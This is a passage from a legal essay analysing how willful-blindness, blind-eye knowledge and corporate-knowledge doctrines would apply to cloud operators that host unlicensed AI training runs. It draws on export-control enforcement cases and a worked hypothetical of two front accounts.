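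The date when willful blindness began also matters. Alito considered what Pentalpha believed before April 1998, when it learned that SEB had sued Sunbeam. If the operator's manager first thought a link highly probable on day 40, and told staff that day not to check, the operator was willfully blind for the remaining 58 days. It earned about $84 million of its $141 million in revenue during those days, and that $84 million would be a sensible starting point for a fine.

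It is unclear how much a defendant must do to satisfy the second requirement. The Court demanded "active efforts" to avoid knowing, but it also cited an Eighth Circuit decision as agreeing on the two requirements, and under that decision it is enough that a person with strong grounds for suspicion "intentionally failed to investigate." On that reading, a manager who leaves the ownership records closed to avoid learning the answer is willfully blind, while one who is too busy to open them is not. The prosecutor therefore needs evidence of why the manager did not look, such as an email or proof that the manager checked every other large account that month.

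The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* observes that the Court had never before held that willful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge, and suggests that the ruling might extend to all federal crimes that require knowledge. An AI training law that punished "knowing" violations would probably cover willful blindness even without mentioning it.

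### Whether willful blindness is knowledge

Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter in Global-Tech, the fryer case. He wrote that "[w]illful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a law by analogy (quoted in General Patent Corporation, *Supreme Court Finds "Willful Blindness" and Induced Infringement in Global-Tech/SEB Patent Case*). As he had similarly argued in Jewell, if a legislature requires knowledge, a court cannot accept a different state of mind just because it seems equally bad.

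One argument for treating willful blindness as knowledge is that people who know enough to avoid the proof effectively know the fact. That is persuasive when somebody is 95% sure, but less so at 75%. The argument that willfully blind defendants are as much to blame as those who know is also weaker than it looks, because a manager who refuses to check might have stopped the training run if a check had confirmed the suspicion, while one who knows and carries on has shown that they would not stop.

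Browning's practical reply is stronger. Many couriers can truthfully testify that they never knew what they were carrying, so a rule that required certainty would acquit them unless the jury wrongly disbelieved them. The same would be true of account managers, who can easily avoid seeing a customer's ownership records. Kennedy objected to judges extending a statute, and that objection doesn't apply when the legislature itself includes willful blindness in its definition of knowledge.

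Jurors may still treat the doctrine as permission to convict anyone who should have asked more questions. This risk is probably greater for a large company than for a courier, because in hindsight there is nearly always some inquiry that a company could have made. The judge should tell the jury plainly that poor procedures are not enough to prove willful blindness.

### Blind eyes and accepted risks

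English lawyers speak of "blind-eye" knowledge, after the story that Admiral Nelson put a telescope to his blind eye at the Battle of Copenhagen so as not to see a signal to withdraw. The House of Lords defined it in a 2001 case about the Star Sea, a ship badly damaged by fire, partly because its captain did not know how to use the extinguishing system properly. The insurers argued that the owners had known the ship was unfit to sail. The judges ruled for the owners, holding that blind-eye knowledge requires a firmly grounded suspicion of specific facts and a deliberate decision not to confirm them, and that even gross negligence is not enough.

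Many civil-law countries use a broader concept called *dolus eventualis*. Under German law, people act intentionally if they recognize that a result is possible and accept it, but only negligently if they seriously trust that it will not happen. The EU's sanctions on Russia contain a similar rule on accepted risks. The table applies each test to a manager who sees a 20% chance of a link and signs the contract without asking.

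| Test | How likely the manager must think the link is | What else is needed | Result at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Highly probable | No actual belief that there is no link | No knowledge |
| Global-Tech | Highly probable | Deliberate action to avoid finding out | Not willfully blind |
| English blind-eye knowledge | Firmly suspected, on specific grounds | A deliberate decision not to confirm it | Probably no knowledge |
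| *Dolus eventualis* | Possible | Acceptance of the possibility | Intentional, if the court infers acceptance |

If a treaty only required its members to punish operators that "knowingly" host unlicensed training, the same conduct by a manager might be a crime in Germany but not in England or the United States. Operators would consider that difference when choosing where to build. The treaty could instead specify the conduct, for example by requiring every member to penalize an operator that sees a listed red flag and makes no inquiry. Each country could then keep its own definition of knowledge for heavier penalties.

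Countries also differ over whether a company can commit a crime. German law does not convict companies but can fine them, including when managers negligently fail to supervise the business and an employee breaks the law as a result. This approach may work better for regulating cloud operators than requiring proof of a guilty state of mind, because poor supervision is easier to prove.

### What a company knows

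A company can only know things through people. US federal courts generally attribute to it what employees learn within the scope of their jobs. They can also convict it of a crime that an employee committed within that scope and at least partly for the company's benefit. The account manager in the running example therefore does not need to be senior for their knowledge to count against the company. In England, prosecutors traditionally had to show that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" had the guilty knowledge, and an account manager would rarely qualify. Parliament widened the rule in 2023 to cover senior managers, but at first only for economic crimes.

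Adding together what several employees know is more controversial. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time handing a teller several checks for smaller amounts. The bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up their work and should not escape liability by dividing up knowledge. The bank was fined $1.24 million.

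Knowledge was easier to prove in that case than the instruction suggests. The customer presented his checks together, so a single teller could see the total, and the jury also heard evidence that the bank had been indifferent to its duties. *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (Savage and McCrary, 2012) lists collective knowledge among the theories that prosecutors use to avoid proving knowledge. The D.C. Circuit rejected the collective knowledge theory in 2010 in a fraud case against the government contractor SAIC, because a jury could have found guilty knowledge by combining pieces of information that innocent employees held separately.

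Adding up what employees know also does not give the operator knowledge of a conclusion that somebody should have drawn but nobody did. Suppose the contracts team knows that one person signed for both Alder and Birch, and the network team knows that the two companies' clusters exchange 40 terabytes a day. Under the First Circuit's approach, the operator knows both facts, but it does not know that the companies are training one model, because no employee has concluded that they are.

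Combining different employees' mental states works even less well for willful blindness. A network engineer might privately think that two customers are 90% likely to be linked, while a finance director who has never heard of either customer cancels a records check to save money. Between them, they believed a link was highly probable and acted deliberately, but neither acted to avoid learning the truth. A court should require that one person, or several acting together, both held the belief and took steps to avoid confirming it.

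### Alerts that nobody read

An operator may have software that automatically compares payers and measures traffic. If the software flagged Alder and Birch on day 10 and nobody opened the alert, the operator had the information but no employee was aware of it. A court would probably find no actual knowledge, unless the law treated the operator as knowing whatever its monitoring system reports. Reason to know is much easier to establish, because the alert was in the operator's own system.

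To prove willful blindness, the prosecutor has to find out why nobody read the alert. The operator was careless if the compliance officer was on vacation without a replacement, but willfully blind if a sales director suspected what the alerts about Alder would show and had them sent to an unused mailbox. The system's history should help, since it will usually show who redirected the alerts and when.

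Proof of willful blindness also depends on what the alert contained. At the invented rates used earlier, a shared payer alone meant only a 4.3% chance that a customer was unlicensed. Someone who read that alert and did nothing would not have believed it highly probable that the customer was unlicensed. If the law imposed a duty to inquire, the operator would have broken it, and a prosecutor should charge that breach instead. An alert that combined the payer with the traffic, at 67%, would be better evidence that someone who suppressed it was trying to avoid learning the truth.

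### Monitoring that nobody built

Willful blindness is hardest to prove against an operator that never installed monitoring. Choosing not to install it is deliberate, but willful blindness also requires a belief about a particular fact, and an operator that made the choice in January could not have believed anything about customers who arrived in March. It may also have made the choice to save money or protect customers' privacy.

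The result could change if the decision came after a warning. Suppose an engineer proposes a traffic monitor and mentions that it would show whether Alder and Birch are one project. A manager who already believes they are cancels the purchase and writes that the company is better off not knowing. The manager has then avoided learning a specific fact. A prosecutor would therefore want every rejected budget request for monitoring and the reasons given at the time.

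A legal duty to monitor removes most of the difficulty of proving willful blindness, as banking law shows. American banks must maintain a program against money laundering. TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years while holding down spending on its controls, and those gaps were themselves evidence of a violation. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in total.

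Monitoring can also protect an honest operator. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises cloud companies to keep logs of who used their systems, when and from where, because the logs may be critical in an investigation.

### Ignored signs in export cases

Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to violate export controls. In 2015, the United States had restricted exports to China's National University of Defense Technology because of its supercomputers, which officials linked to nuclear-weapons research. Cadence kept selling to the university under another name. Its head of sales in China emailed colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive, and employees in China hid the true customer from the company's export-compliance staff.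 The resolution included a $95 million civil penalty and $45 million in forfeitures, according to Morrison Foerster.

Cadence admitted these facts in court by pleading guilty, so they are better established than the facts in most export cases. They also show how employees' knowledge is imputed to a company. The compliance staff were deceived, but Cadence was held responsible because the sales staff knew who the customer was. The situation is similar to that of a cloud operator whose account manager hides a customer's ownership from the compliance officer.

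The hard-drive maker Seagate settled with BIS in April 2023 for $300 million, without a criminal case. BIS alleged that Seagate had shipped about 7.4 million drives to the Chinese company Huawei after a 2020 rule extended license requirements to many foreign-made products. Seagate's two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate announced that it would continue. It said it had believed its sales were lawful. Seagate knew who its customer was, but it ignored its competitors' withdrawal as a sign that the sales might be illegal. A cloud operator should likewise take notice if every competitor has refused an order, saying it needs a license.

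A company can face a large penalty for misreading the law even if it had a legal theory for its conduct. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* reports that Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay over $252 million for 56 shipments to a restricted Chinese chipmaker. According to Mondaq, BIS rejected the company's reliance on "substantial transformation" because it is a customs concept that does not appear in the EAR.

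A much smaller settlement from April 2026 concerned a company that apparently had not checked its exports at all. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes 18 violations by Coastal, a California manufacturer, involving about $400,000 worth of brushes for two restricted Chinese companies. BIS alleged that Coastal had no formal export-compliance procedures or did not know that it needed licenses, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty but suspended it because Coastal had little ability to pay. Coastal could not use ignorance as a defense because civil liability under the EAR does not require knowledge.

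The most relevant case of 2026 is still at the allegation stage. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges in March against a co-founder of a server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, claiming to be the final user, and that many went to China in unmarked boxes. The maker's compliance team allegedly found thousands of dummy servers when it came to inspect the purchase. Before a later government inspection, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

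Fortune (2026) identified the server maker as Supermicro and reported in March that prosecutors had not accused the company itself. Supermicro said the alleged conduct violated its policies and controls, according to CFO Dive. If the allegations are true, Supermicro's co-founder knew where the servers were going and the company earned revenue from the sales, so the usual rules of imputation might have supported charging the company. But prosecutors can decline to bring a charge, and here they allege that the insiders deceived the compliance team.

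In December, prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the case as a defendant (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). According to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026), prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, and used his own companies as fronts to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The co-founder is awaiting trial, and the government describes Shao and the Taiwan manager as fugitives. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation.

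According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. A request for records does not prove that a customer has done anything wrong, but a supplier that received one and asked no questions would struggle to claim later that it had noticed nothing unusual.

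None of these cases penalized a cloud operator for a customer's training. Even the charges involving Megaspeed concern servers that allegedly went to China, not models trained on rented machines. Prosecutors had little legal basis for such a case before BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would expressly extend export controls to remote access. A first case against an operator would probably concern the customer's identity and how much computing power it used, which are easier to prove than what it trained.

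### Four versions of the same run

In each version below, the cloud accounts Alder and Birch are fronts for one developer. One bank account pays both bills, the two clusters exchange 40 terabytes a day, and their joint training run passes 10^26 FLOP without a license. An operator that hosts such a run with the required state of mind breaks the law, and the only dispute is whether this operator had that state of mind about the link between the two cloud accounts.

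| What happened | Actual knowledge | Willful blindness | Reason to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody looked:** the records sat in separate systems, and no employee suspected anything | No | No | Probably, if the court considers the records together |
| **Unread alert:** software matched the payer and the traffic on day 10, but the alert went to a former employee's mailbox | No | No, unless somebody arranged this to avoid the answer | Yes |
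| **Suppressed questions:** the account manager wrote that the customers were "almost certainly the same people" and told staff not to compare their records | Possibly, if the jury infers it from the email | Yes | Yes |
| **Deceived inquiry:** the compliance officer asked about both signs and received convincing false evidence | No | No | No, if the explanation fitted the operator's own measurements |

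The operator that never looked can best defend itself by arguing that its payment and traffic records were kept separate. A reasonable person who saw both would have thought a link more likely than not, but no one at the company did. The strength of this defense depends on the dispute over collective knowledge, so the prosecutor could lose in a court that follows the D.C. Circuit. If the law required operators to compare these records for large accounts every month, the prosecutor could charge the operator with failing to do so.

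An operator with an unread alert can't make that argument, because its software had already connected the two facts. Under a reason-to-know rule, an operator that bought monitoring software and neglected it is therefore easier to convict than one that bought none. Unless the law requires monitoring, some lawyers will advise their clients not to install the software.

The account manager's email comes close to proving both of the Global-Tech requirements by itself. The words "almost certainly" show belief in a high probability, and the instruction to staff is a deliberate action to avoid confirming it. The operator might reply that the manager was protecting a sales commission. That argument should fail in an American court, because keeping two large customers also benefited the company. An English court applying the traditional rule might ask whether the manager was senior enough for the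 manager's state of mind to count as the company's.

In the last version, suppose the customers produced a contract under which each cleaned training data for the other, and a corrupt bank employee confirmed a false account of who was paying. The contract would explain heavy traffic in both directions, and an officer who asks and believes a plausible answer has tried to learn the truth rather than avoid it. If the contract had covered only sales of data from Alder to Birch, the return traffic would have contradicted it, and an officer who accepted it anyway might have had reason to know.

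The operator could still lose if the account manager had helped to prepare the false contract, because an American court could attribute the manager's actual knowledge to the operator even though the compliance officer was fooled. Cadence pleaded guilty after its sales staff had withheld information from its compliance staff, whereas prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder without accusing the company. A training law should settle in advance how to treat such cases, perhaps by reducing the company's penalty if its compliance staff made a proper inquiry and other employees deceived them.
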